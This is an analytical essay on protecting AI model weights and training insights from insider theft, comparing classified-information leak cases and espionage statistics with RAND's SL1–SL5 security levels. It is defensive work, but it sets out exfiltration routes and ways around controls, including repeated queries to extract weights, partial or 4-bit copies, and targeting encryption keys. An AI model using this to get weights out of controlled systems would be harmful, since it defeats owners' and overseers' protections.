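Copying by hand gets around rules on removable media, printers and phones, but only for small amounts of information. Someone who copied out 10,000 characters a day would need more than 270,000 years to write down a terabyte. Hand copying is therefore no threat to the weights themselves, but it is a serious threat to anything short that helps a thief reach or use them, such as a password, a network diagram or a description of how a company trains its models.

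### Older access and newer pleas

Several other prosecutions ended between 2024 and 2026, but they show less about the new controls. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, gathered military information from restricted government systems and sold it to someone he knew was a foreign national. He pleaded guilty to every charge in a March 2024 indictment, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty*. In July 2025 a civilian Air Force employee named Slater admitted conspiring to transmit national defence information, which carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty* (2025).

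Joseph Schmidt, a former Army sergeant, received four years in prison for trying to deliver defence information to China and for keeping such information. The Justice Department's *Former JBLM soldier pleads guilty to attempting to share military secrets* gave his dates of service as January 2015 to January 2020, so he had left the Army before any of the 2023 reforms. Monitoring current staff cannot catch a former employee using material they kept. An AI company has the same exposure whenever an engineer changes jobs.

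The most senior of these defendants was John Bolton, once President Trump's national security adviser. In 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of retaining national defence information, under a deal that resolved all 18 counts against him. He had sent classified information to family members from personal accounts, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*, and a hacker allegedly linked to Iran later broke into one of his personal email accounts. Bolton apparently never meant a foreign state to see any of it. A researcher who copied a model to a personal computer for convenience would create the same risk, because an outside thief would then only have to break into that computer.

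## How often cleared people leak, and what the known cases can prove

The public knows about Bolton, Laatsch and the other offenders only because investigators caught them. Several million Americans held clearances in the same years, and nearly all of them, as far as anyone knows, took nothing. The known cases are much better evidence of how a cleared person can get secrets out of a building than of how often it happens. An AI company would want to know how often before deciding whether 30 or 1,000 of its staff should be able to copy its weights.

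### Counting the cleared and the caught

The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, appears to contain the most recent public count of cleared people across the whole government. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, but only 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning that an agency had briefed them and they could see it. Agencies had approved the rest, such as people supporting the military, in case they needed access at short notice.

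Newer figures cover only the Defense Department. ClearanceJobs read an official chart as showing about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal year 2026, more than the whole government had in 2019, and 2.2 to 2.4 million in access over the past several years. The eligible total is high partly because the chart counts people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, according to notes to its latest edition in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It is high even though the chart omits four intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The number of people in access is steadier and more useful here, because people without access have no classified material to steal.

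All these headcounts are rough. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee vetting in 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. Hardly any counts exist from before 2010, and the 2012 tally of 4.9 million was only the third the government had ever made, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million by 2015, according to the same group's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016).

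The fullest public list of offenders comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre on personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. It counts people who were convicted, and those who defected, died or struck a deal first if there was clear evidence against them. It includes people who leaked to the press, such as Manning and Snowden. Herbig worked from newspapers, biographies and published case histories, and acknowledged that there were undoubtedly more cases that had not been uncovered or made public.

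Herbig's figures, added together, show that 138 of the 209 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62, 21 had an accomplice with access, and ten relied on their memory of classified information they had once been allowed to see. Relying on memory would not work for model weights, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data.

### From a yearly rate to a risk

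Suppose each person who can copy a company's weights has a probability p of stealing them in a given year, and that people decide independently. The chance that none of n people steals them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a theft is about 9.5 per cent a year with 1,000 people and about 0.3 per cent with 30.

The 1 in 10,000 rate is only an illustration, and the known cases imply a far lower one. Herbig's list has 37 people who held clearances when they began spying or leaking between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. Among the 2.95 million people who had access to classified information in 2019, that would be a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 2.1 million per person. This assumes that the 2019 headcount is typical of the whole period and that the list is complete. At 1 in 10,000, about 295 people would have begun spying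 or leaking every year.

People with Top Secret clearances appear on the list at about three times the rate of people with lower clearances. Twenty-six of them began in those 26 years, an average of one a year, from a group that numbered about 1.25 million in 2019. The table uses both rates and adds a row for the possibility that investigators miss nine out of ten Top Secret thefts. That proportion is a guess.

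| Assumed yearly chance per person | Basis | 30 people, one year | 1,000 people, one year | 1,000 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.1 million | Known cases, everyone in access | 0.0014% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1.25 million | Known cases, Top Secret only | 0.0024% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 125,000 | Top Secret, if nine in ten go unnoticed | 0.024% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | 0.3% | 9.5% | 63% |

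Cutting access from 1,000 people to 30 reduces the yearly risk about thirtyfold in every row, so a company doesn't need to know p to see that giving fewer people access is safer. Experts disagree, though, about how few people a laboratory can manage with.

Deciding how much to spend on security requires some estimate of p, the chance that a given cleared person leaks in a given year. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the government should counter espionage in ways whose benefits outweigh their costs. If a theft of weights would do $1 billion of damage, and 1,000 people have access and leak at the known Top Secret rate, the expected loss is about $800,000 a year, which is too little to justify much of a security department. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about $95 million a year. Expensive controls are therefore justified only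 if the true rate for weights is much higher than the recorded rate for secrets, or if the damage would be much more than $1 billion. Both seem plausible to me, but the known leaks are not enough to establish either.

### Why the rate for weights is probably higher

The recorded rate is an average over people with access to material of very different value. A clerk with a Secret clearance may see a few manuals in a year, while an engineer who can export a frontier model can take a single file that a foreign government would pay a great deal for. The higher rate among Top Secret holders fits the idea that more valuable material attracts more theft, although agencies may also watch those people more closely and catch more of them.

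A foreign intelligence service also chooses whom to approach. If it makes ten approaches a year to people who can copy the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent, whether the company has 30 such people or 1,000. The same formula applies, but n is now the number of approaches. Shrinking the group therefore does less against a determined recruiter than the table suggests, though a company can brief and look after 30 people much more easily than 1,000.

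Shrinking the group works better against volunteers than against recruits, and most offenders volunteer. Of the 66 offenders since 1990 whose start Herbig could classify, 39 volunteered and 27 were recruited, 11 of those by a friend or relative. The formula is only an approximation for a close-knit team, because people who recruit one another don't decide independently.

There are also reasons to think the risk is lower. A large file is harder to take than a report, and not every attempt succeeds. In 54 of Herbig's 209 cases, the authorities stopped the person before any information reached a recipient. But FBI agents posing as foreign buyers caught several of these people, a method that works only if the FBI notices the would-be spy first.

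### Thefts nobody found and secrets nobody took

Cases can take decades to reach a list like Herbig's. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. She later worked as a lawyer for several US agencies, and the public learned of the charges against her only in 2013. Velazquez also recruited Ana Montes, who reported to Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on the country. After the FBI arrested Montes, she told them about Velazquez.

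This delay makes recent years look better than they were. Herbig found that 37 per cent of offenders who began before 1980 spied for five years or more, compared with 18 per cent of those who began since 1990, and called the trend "heartening". Some of the improvement may be real, but someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and someone who began in 2000 and has never come under suspicion isn't on the list.

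A collection of famous leaks can't show that classification doesn't work, because outsiders hear about leaks but can't count the secrets that were kept. Measuring how well the controls work would require knowing how many thefts they blocked and how many people thought about stealing something and gave up. No public list has either number, and there is no comparison group of people who handled the same secrets without the controls.

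The small number of known leaks among millions of cleared people could mean that vetting works, that controls work, or that most people would never leak anyway. An AI company that copied the system would benefit fully only if the first two explanations were right. If the third is right, its staff might be just as unlikely to leak without clearances.

### When somebody broke the rules

Many leaks happened because somebody ignored a rule, so defenders of classification can argue that the rules are sound and people should follow them. Manning's unit tolerated personal discs in a secure room, and Teixeira's colleagues did not report him. The argument is weaker for Snowden and Schulte, because the NSA did not yet require two people for every transfer to removable media, and the CIA's development network met all the agency's requirements.

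Even where the argument is right about the cause, it doesn't help much. The protection a company gets from classified handling depends on how well its own staff follow the rules, including on the night shift and several years after the last scare.

An older case in Herbig's study shows how this can go wrong at a private firm. The Acme Reporting Company transcribed secret testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees. In 1985 its messengers included Randy Jeffries, who had no clearance and had worked there for two months. His tasks included destroying classified pages, which he tore in four and put in a dumpster in an alley. He took a pile home and offered it to the Soviets. Acme was a cleared facility, but it had been lying to government auditors about its procedures. The auditors changed how they audited companies as a result.

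Most of the rules that failed in the known cases depended on people obeying them. A ban on personal discs, for example, does not stop a thief who ignores it. A server that can send out only a small amount of data each day works even when nobody is paying attention, as long as nobody can quietly change the limit. The failures are therefore strong evidence against copying those rules, but much weaker evidence against technical limits.

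### Motives and penalties

Manning, Snowden and Winner all sought publication, which is unusual among known offenders. Herbig counted 77 attempts to pass information by offenders who began since 1990, and only seven were to the American public. China was the intended or actual recipient in 15, the Soviet Union or Russia in nine, and Cuba in seven.

People who steal weights are also unlikely to want to publish them. A whistleblower who thinks a company is hiding a dangerous model would do better to leak test results or emails, which a journalist can read. Someone who believes powerful models should be open to everyone might post the weights online, as happened with LLaMA. But theft for money or for a foreign state seems more likely, and then no publication would alert the company.

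Money is a weaker guide to who might leak than one would expect. It was a motive for 28 per cent of offenders since 1990, and 68 per cent received no payment. Divided loyalties were a motive for 22 per cent. High salaries at AI companies may remove one temptation, but they would do little to deter an employee who sympathises with another country or resents a manager.

Classification could raise the penalties for some thefts. Giving defence information to a foreign government can bring life in prison, and in some circumstances death. Economic espionage, the closest offence for stealing an ordinary trade secret, carries at most 15 years. A classification marking would make the defence-information charge easier to prove.

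It is less clear whether this would deter anyone. Herbig found that sentences have become shorter in recent decades, and they are hard to predict. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, received 30 years for leaving secrets in a park for FBI agents he thought were Russians. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor who told his Chinese girlfriend about nuclear war plans, received just over seven years.

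Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Some would-be spies seem to misjudge that likelihood. The press has widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies of likely buyers, yet 13 of the 56 offenders since 1990 whose method Herbig knew began by contacting an embassy. Others have avoided extradition by moving abroad, Snowden to Russia and Velazquez to Sweden. A state that wanted a model badly enough could offer the thief refuge. These cases can't show that penalties fail, however, because they don't include anyone whom penalties deterred.

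### Cryptographic keys and nuclear secrets

The government guards some secrets, such as cryptographic keys, more strictly than ordinary classified documents. These secrets are a closer match for model weights, a single file that few people should be able to access. Anyone who has the key to a coded military message can read it, much as anyone who has the weights can run the model.

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, he kept spying through other people, including his brother, his son and a friend who was still serving. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife. Eleven Americans were arrested for espionage that year, then a record. The Defense Department founded PERSEREC in response to Walker's case.

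Military rules for Top Secret keys now require two-person integrity, which means nobody may handle the material alone. This would have been a serious obstacle to Walker when he worked by himself. It would have been a smaller one once he had a ring, if two of its members had ever worked in the same place. About one in seven of the offenders Herbig studied came to espionage through a friend or relative, so a company should not assume that two people who approve a copy of its weights are independent. Choosing the second person at random from a different team would help.

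The military changes its cryptographic keys often, so a stolen key soon stops working on new messages, and Walker had to keep stealing them. A thief needs to steal a model's weights only once, because the copy keeps working.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it exists, whoever produces it. A similar law for weights would avoid the question of whether the government owns or controls them, but it would not stop a cleared scientist from copying files. In 1999 the government charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with copying design files onto an unsecured computer system and portable tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling the information, and they dropped the other 58.

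The small number of nuclear states is weak evidence that strict classification would keep a model from spreading, because a country with a stolen bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors look for. Powerful chips, which someone with stolen weights would need, are much easier to buy.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that an organisation can misjudge its own security. According to its official history, written in 1944, prompt action had prevented spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information. Counterintelligence agents had gone to great lengths, and one worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. The history recorded more than 1,500 leaks, many of them probably loose talk. But Soviet agents and sympathisers had already penetrated the project, as the Federation of American Scientists'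 *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) recounts.

One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb and confessed in 1950, after they had tested one of their own. Another was Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he first passed on information. The government never prosecuted Hall, and the public did not learn what he had done until the 1990s.

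## 2024: RAND's five security levels for AI weights

The Manhattan Project judged its security by the leaks it had found, and so missed the worst ones. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published at the end of May 2024, starts from the attackers instead. It lists the ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could manage each one, and works out what a company would need to stop them. Its judgements about what was feasible apply to 2024.

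### How RAND built the scale

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to their methods chapter (their conclusion gives 31). Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry and two were experts on insider threats. The other 18 were current or former employees of companies building the most capable models. RAND also thanked Chris Inglis, the NSA's deputy director when Snowden left, and Anne Neuberger, the chief risk officer the agency appointed afterwards.

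The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a method if attackers had already used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. The experts scored how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against a hypothetical average technology company with ordinary security. Scores ran from 1, for a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, for more than 80 per cent.

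RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each one.

| Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Who this includes | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone | SL2 |
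| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Many intelligence agencies; the leading states can mount more than 100 such operations a year | SL4 |
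| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND first placed the defence against each attack at the lowest level whose attackers had scored above 1 for that attack, then adjusted the lists with the experts. It offered the result as a rough guide for security teams, not a formal standard. RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority ones.

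RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Off-the-shelf products couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state, and some of the necessary hardware didn't exist. Companies would probably also need help from the government's security agencies.

Part of this has since changed. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, operators can use proven technology to build very secure centres for running models, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and few people on site. That would suit a government department better than a company with millions of customers. Members of the 2024 team have proposed a national sprint towards SL5 in an essay published by IFP, a Washington think tank. SL5 was evidently still a goal in May 2026, when the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

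### Where the insiders are

SL2 roughly matches good industry practice. A company keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, logs every sensitive action and checks its network for stray copies. But the whole development team may still have access, and RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". A company could meet every SL2 requirement and still lose its model to an insider like Schulte.

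SL3 is the first level that counts insiders as attackers, alongside crime syndicates. Although a disgruntled employee has access and a criminal gang has money and skill, RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about as much. SL3 includes the measures for both, and some work against either kind of attacker. For example, if an engineer can't copy the weights, neither can an outsider who has stolen the engineer's log-in, as the OPM intruders stole a contractor's.

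At the higher levels, the insider may be working for a state. The experts scored bribery and extortion at 4 for OC3 and OC4, and at 5 for OC5. They scored planting a job candidate at only 1 for OC3, but at 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A state can train agents to be strong applicants for sensitive jobs and decide later which employer to target. It can also put pressure on the company, for example through an investor who promotes a partnership that comes with access.

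RAND warned that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and tailor his story to the employee's beliefs. Someone who thinks the company is too secretive might hear about a campaign for openness, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down. An engineer with Snowden's stated motives could therefore hand a model to a foreign intelligence service without knowing it. The FBI deceived Laatsch in a similar way by having an agent pose as a foreign official.

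The scores are informed guesses. The experts disagreed more about bribery, extortion and planted staff than about ordinary hacking, and only two of them specialised in insider threats. But the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk that deserved a lot of effort.

### Working on weights without holding them

SL3 cuts the number of people with access. RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a limited connection, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Permissions would expire unless renewed.

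More importantly, even these people couldn't simply open the file and copy it. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights themselves, so RAND described three ways to let people work with them at less risk:

- The company provides a small set of approved functions. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher adjusting the model sends inputs and gets the final results, then sends corrections and gets back only the corrections for the inputs.
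- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but only a trickle of data can leave it.
- Researchers work freely in an isolated room, on computers with no outside connection, and can't bring in or take out any device.

The approved functions are hard to design. RAND pointed out that even if a function returned only one weight, an engineer could run it repeatedly until he had them all. It also acknowledged that many existing tools gave full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally. Moving to SL3 would therefore have meant rebuilding some everyday research software.

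At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. RAND considered it critical that nobody could bypass these approvals through an override or another route to the files. These rules resemble the two-person rule that the NSA lacked when Snowden was copying files.

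The insider-threat programme at SL3 is more conventional. The company checks the background of every employee, screens people with access to the weights every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material. In almost 40 per cent of cases, other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. Teixeira's colleagues noticed four times, which suggests that noticing is easier than acting on it.

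RAND also wanted companies to enforce security rules in software wherever possible, for instance by disabling USB ports for unapproved devices. It cited email meant for the US military as an example of what happens otherwise. People kept typing .ml, Mali's internet domain, instead of .mil, and sent millions of messages to the wrong address.

Some SL4 measures would have helped the CIA in 2016. Schulte deleted hundreds of log files, and at SL4 a company uses hardware that makes its logs impossible to edit. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours for approval, so that colleagues can see it and object. But that delay would not have helped against Schulte, because he used a session he had already opened and didn't need to change any code.

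SL4 also involves closer scrutiny of staff. The company monitors people with direct access to the weights, under a programme modelled on the one for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also occasionally tests employees' integrity. RAND conceded that nobody is sure how well such tests predict misconduct, though some forms do seem to deter it. The security team gets what RAND called "unreasonable" power, including a veto over product decisions.

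At SL5, nobody works with the system alone, even with full authorisation. The company also provides physical protection and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, because vetting can't stop someone from threatening an employee's family. RAND called for eight independent layers of defence at this level, up from two at SL3, each meant to hold even if all the others failed. Supervised access is meant to stop a lone insider, but the NSA's slow progress on two-person access suggests that a company could adopt the rule long before it worked.

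### How few people, and how slow a connection

The suggested caps of 100, 50 and 20 people are a compromise between the experts' views. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

A large laboratory could probably manage with 20 people if access means being able to copy the weights, but a limit of 20 would stop much of its research if access means being able to experiment on the model. RAND thought restricted interfaces could ease this conflict considerably, because they let a company cut the number of people who can copy the weights without cutting the number who can experiment on the model.

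Reducing the number of people with access might not have removed Snowden or Schulte, though. Administrators are among the last to lose access when a company cuts it, so the few who remain need the closest supervision.

The experts also disagreed strongly about output-rate limits, which cap how much data can leave a system that has access to the weights. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and would do little harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely hinder legitimate work.

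### A terabyte against two gigabytes

Suppose the only way out of a protected system is a link that carries one megabit a second, which is slow even for a home connection. Copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. Two gigabytes of documents, a little more than the text of the cables that Manning took, would take about 4.4 hours. Someone could copy the documents during one of Teixeira's night shifts, but stealing the weights would require using the link's full capacity for three months without being questioned.

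Three months isn't long compared with the known cases, though. Teixeira leaked for more than a year, and the CIA took ten and a half months to learn of Schulte's theft. Over a year, a one-megabit-per-second link could carry almost four terabytes.

RAND had much tighter limits in mind. In one of its SL3 examples, a server releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits the system's total outbound network traffic each year to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5 per cent.

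The table compares these rates with copying to a portable drive.

| What the thief takes | One megabit a second | 400 kilobytes an hour | Portable drive at 500 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.3 seconds | Almost no time |
| 2 gigabytes of documents | 4.4 hours | About 7 months | 4 seconds |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 93 days | About 285 years | 33 minutes |

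A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour keeps the weights safe from anyone using that connection. But it doesn't stop someone from copying them to a portable drive, so it protects the weights only if companies also control every other way of taking them out. That is why RAND wanted companies at SL4 to remove USB ports or fill them with glue.

A thief may not need the whole file either. Companies often store each weight in 8 or 16 bits, but a 4-bit copy can still work well. Many models are also a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network handle each piece of text, and RAND thought that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. It advised companies to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. A one-terabyte model would then be treated as 100 gigabytes, which would take about nine days to copy over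 the one-megabit link.

The same caution applies to one of RAND's examples, in which up to 50 approved researchers' accounts may each take out one gigabyte a month. One researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for 100 gigabytes. That rate would far exceed the total limit of 1 per cent of the model's size a year that RAND suggested elsewhere for the same kind of server.

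In 2024 RAND estimated that some frontier models were a terabyte or larger. Companies that keep their weights private rarely disclose the size, so openly published models are the best guide. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2025, has about a trillion. At 4 bits per weight, they would take up roughly 340 and 500 gigabytes. Newer private models may be much larger, which would make limits on the rate of outgoing data more effective, but RAND warned that such limits might stop being workable if small models became dangerous.

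Encryption protects the weights, but a thief can then target the key, which is much smaller. From SL2 upwards, a company encrypts its stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which would fit on a sticky note. The key is useless without the encrypted file, but an accomplice might already have taken that from a poorly guarded backup. A key is too short for rate limits to stop someone from leaking it, so it needs the protection governments give their most sensitive short secrets.

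Confidential computing, which RAND recommended at SL4, is one way to make sure that no person ever holds the key. A processor creates the key inside a sealed area and decrypts the weights only there. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but the technology for AI chips was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

Finally, a company can't lock its weights away like a stored document, because it earns money by running them. Every answer to a customer sends data out of the system. If output were limited to 5 per cent of the model's size a year, a one-terabyte model could send out about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens. A popular service produces far more than that. The company could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but it would have to guard every copy.

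The sceptics therefore seem to have the better argument about models in commercial service, where a company might instead need hardware that runs the model but can't release its weights. RAND proposed such hardware for SL5 but knew of no existing version. The supporters of rate limits have the better argument about a new model that only researchers use, since most of them need to see results and charts, which contain very little data.

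### Ideas short enough to say aloud

The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the 2024 scale to the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These include some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, and they are too small for their size to make theft harder. Between 2012 and 2023, advances in these methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

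Many of these insights are short. Participants in the study said that some of the most important ones, such as the attention mechanism central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even at 400 kilobytes an hour, someone could send out a one-kilobyte description in nine seconds, and an employee could also just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

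Unlike stolen weights, which can be used at once, a stolen training method is useful only to someone with computing power, data and skilled engineers. But it may improve every model they train afterwards, so for a state with a large AI programme of its own, it could be worth more than any single model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. They listed 44 attack methods, including six specific to insights, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing an employee into conversation. Former employees were a risk at every level, because even an amateur could exploit what they knew.

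The main defence is to divide the insights into compartments. At the second level, a company does this informally by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. By the fourth, it separates compartments with encryption and restricts employees' foreign travel and social media posts. The experts accepted that such measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of the most elaborate physical protections, while most experts from the intelligence agencies thought they were essential for defending against states.

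Past leaks by cleared insiders are a better guide to protecting these insights than to protecting weights, because most leakers took things that people could read and pass on. Need-to-know and compartments are the parts of the classification system designed for this problem.

For the fifth and highest security level, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends cleared staff, no remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These measures are not enough on their own. The Manhattan Project housed its scientists in a closed town at Los Alamos, and Fuchs and Hall still told the Soviets how the bomb worked.

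## 2024 to 2026: Classified controls set against the security levels, one by one

Cleared staff, travel restrictions and several other measures on RAND's list come from the handling of classified information. RAND built its five levels around attackers, but in places it told companies to match an existing government standard. Those references show roughly how much of the classified system the scale adopts, and at which level.

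### Standards written for unclassified data

At SL3, RAND asks companies to implement NIST SP 800-171 or something equivalent. These are requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for contractors whose own systems hold controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. RAND also refers to Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the top tier of the Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors. Level 3 aims to protect the same kind of information against skilled, persistent hackers. The department was still defining Level 3 in mid-2024, so RAND told companies to add its measures later.

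The reference for SL4 is FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the federal programme that assesses cloud services for government use. It is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm.

None of these standards covers classified information. Full classified handling appears only at SL5, where any system that holds the weights or can reach them should have protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI. A few classified practices appear at SL4, where a company runs an insider-threat programme at least as good as the national policy that followed Manning's leak and uses DCSA's guidelines on foreign ownership to help vet its investors.

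In each case RAND calls for the measures without requiring certification. A company can reach SL3 without a CMMC assessment, SL4 without FedRAMP approval, and SL5 without government accreditation of its rooms. This spares companies a great deal of paperwork, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that the measures exist.

### One of seventeen

TS/SCI equivalence is one of 17 measures that SL5 adds to those in the four lower levels. The others include armed guards, formal proofs that key hardware works correctly, and a rule that nobody can recover a lost encryption key. RAND treats equivalence as necessary but insufficient and doesn't say why, though the reason is fairly clear from the other measures.

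A company needs TS/SCI protection because a state can spy on an ordinary office in ways a criminal gang usually can't, such as listening through a wall or picking up a computer's radio emissions. The rules for TS/SCI were written with such opponents in mind. But they mostly govern who gets into the room, and rely heavily on the trustworthiness of anyone with a good reason to be there. Manning and Teixeira both worked in secure rooms, and Schulte stole from a network the CIA had accredited.

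It is also hard for a company to check whether its controls are "equivalent". Some of the specifications are public, including those for building a SCIF, but RAND advises companies to consult the relevant government bodies for the rest. A company working alone could therefore follow every published rule and still not know whether it had met the full standard.

### The controls and the leaks that tested them

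No single document governs how classified information is handled. NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, and agencies use CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, to choose controls from it for their most sensitive systems. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) covers the construction of SCIFs. A 1992 memorandum, TEMPEST/1-92, sets test requirements for signals that equipment gives off unintentionally, a problem the government calls TEMPEST. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, covers eligibility for access and need-to-know.

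The table sets these rules beside RAND's levels and the leaks described in earlier sections.

| Control | Main governing document | RAND level that asks for it | Leak that tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Executive Order 12968 and the thirteen adjudicative guidelines | SL3: checks on all staff, with screening every six months for those who can reach the weights | Snowden and Teixeira, who both passed |
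| Need-to-know and compartments | Executive Orders 12968 and 13526 | SL1: only the access a job needs. SL3: caps on numbers | Manning, Winner and Teixeira, who opened material their work did not require |
| SCIF construction | ICD 705 | SL5 | Manning and Teixeira carried material out; no public test of the walls |
| Emanations shielding | TEMPEST/1-92 | SL4: protection against the simplest attacks. SL5: full protection | No public test |
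| Network isolation | CNSSI 1253 and SP 800-53 | SL3: one of three options. SL5: all weights outside specialised secure hardware | Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, who took material from isolated networks |
| Removable media | CNSSI 1253 and SP 800-53 | SL3: block unapproved devices. SL4: remove or glue up ports | Manning and Snowden |
| Activity monitoring | Executive Order 13587 and the 2012 minimum standards | SL2: logs. SL3: automatic detection of anomalies. SL4: match the national policy | Schulte, on an unmonitored network; Teixeira, whom colleagues noticed before any alert did |
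| Two-person control | No general rule; SP 800-53 includes it as an optional extra | SL3: copying weights and changing sensitive code. SL5: all work with the system | Snowden, whose transfers needed no second person |

The last column covers leaks by cleared people, so it is most informative about the controls that restrain them. SCIF walls and shielding are meant to stop outsiders, and a foreign service that had got past them would have good reason to keep quiet. An entry of "No public test" therefore doesn't show that a control works.

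The most striking difference is two-person control, which RAND calls for two levels below the one equivalent to TS/SCI, although ordinary Top Secret handling does not generally require it. A company that copied only the rules for classified documents would lack the control that would have most hindered Snowden. It would spend a lot of money on secure rooms before making it hard for one engineer to copy the weights.

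### About 300 connections that should not exist

The table's row on network isolation covers people who carried material out by hand, but isolated networks can also connect to the internet by accident. Many Secret and Top Secret networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, which they should never be able to do. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year on such networks.

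The figure comes from one person's remark, and RAND does not make clear whether it covers one network or many combined, how long the connections lasted, or whether any data escaped. If it covers the whole government, each network may go for months without an incident. The figure is still useful because the operators of these networks have decades of practice and a legal duty to keep them separate. An AI company isolating a data centre for the first time would probably do worse.

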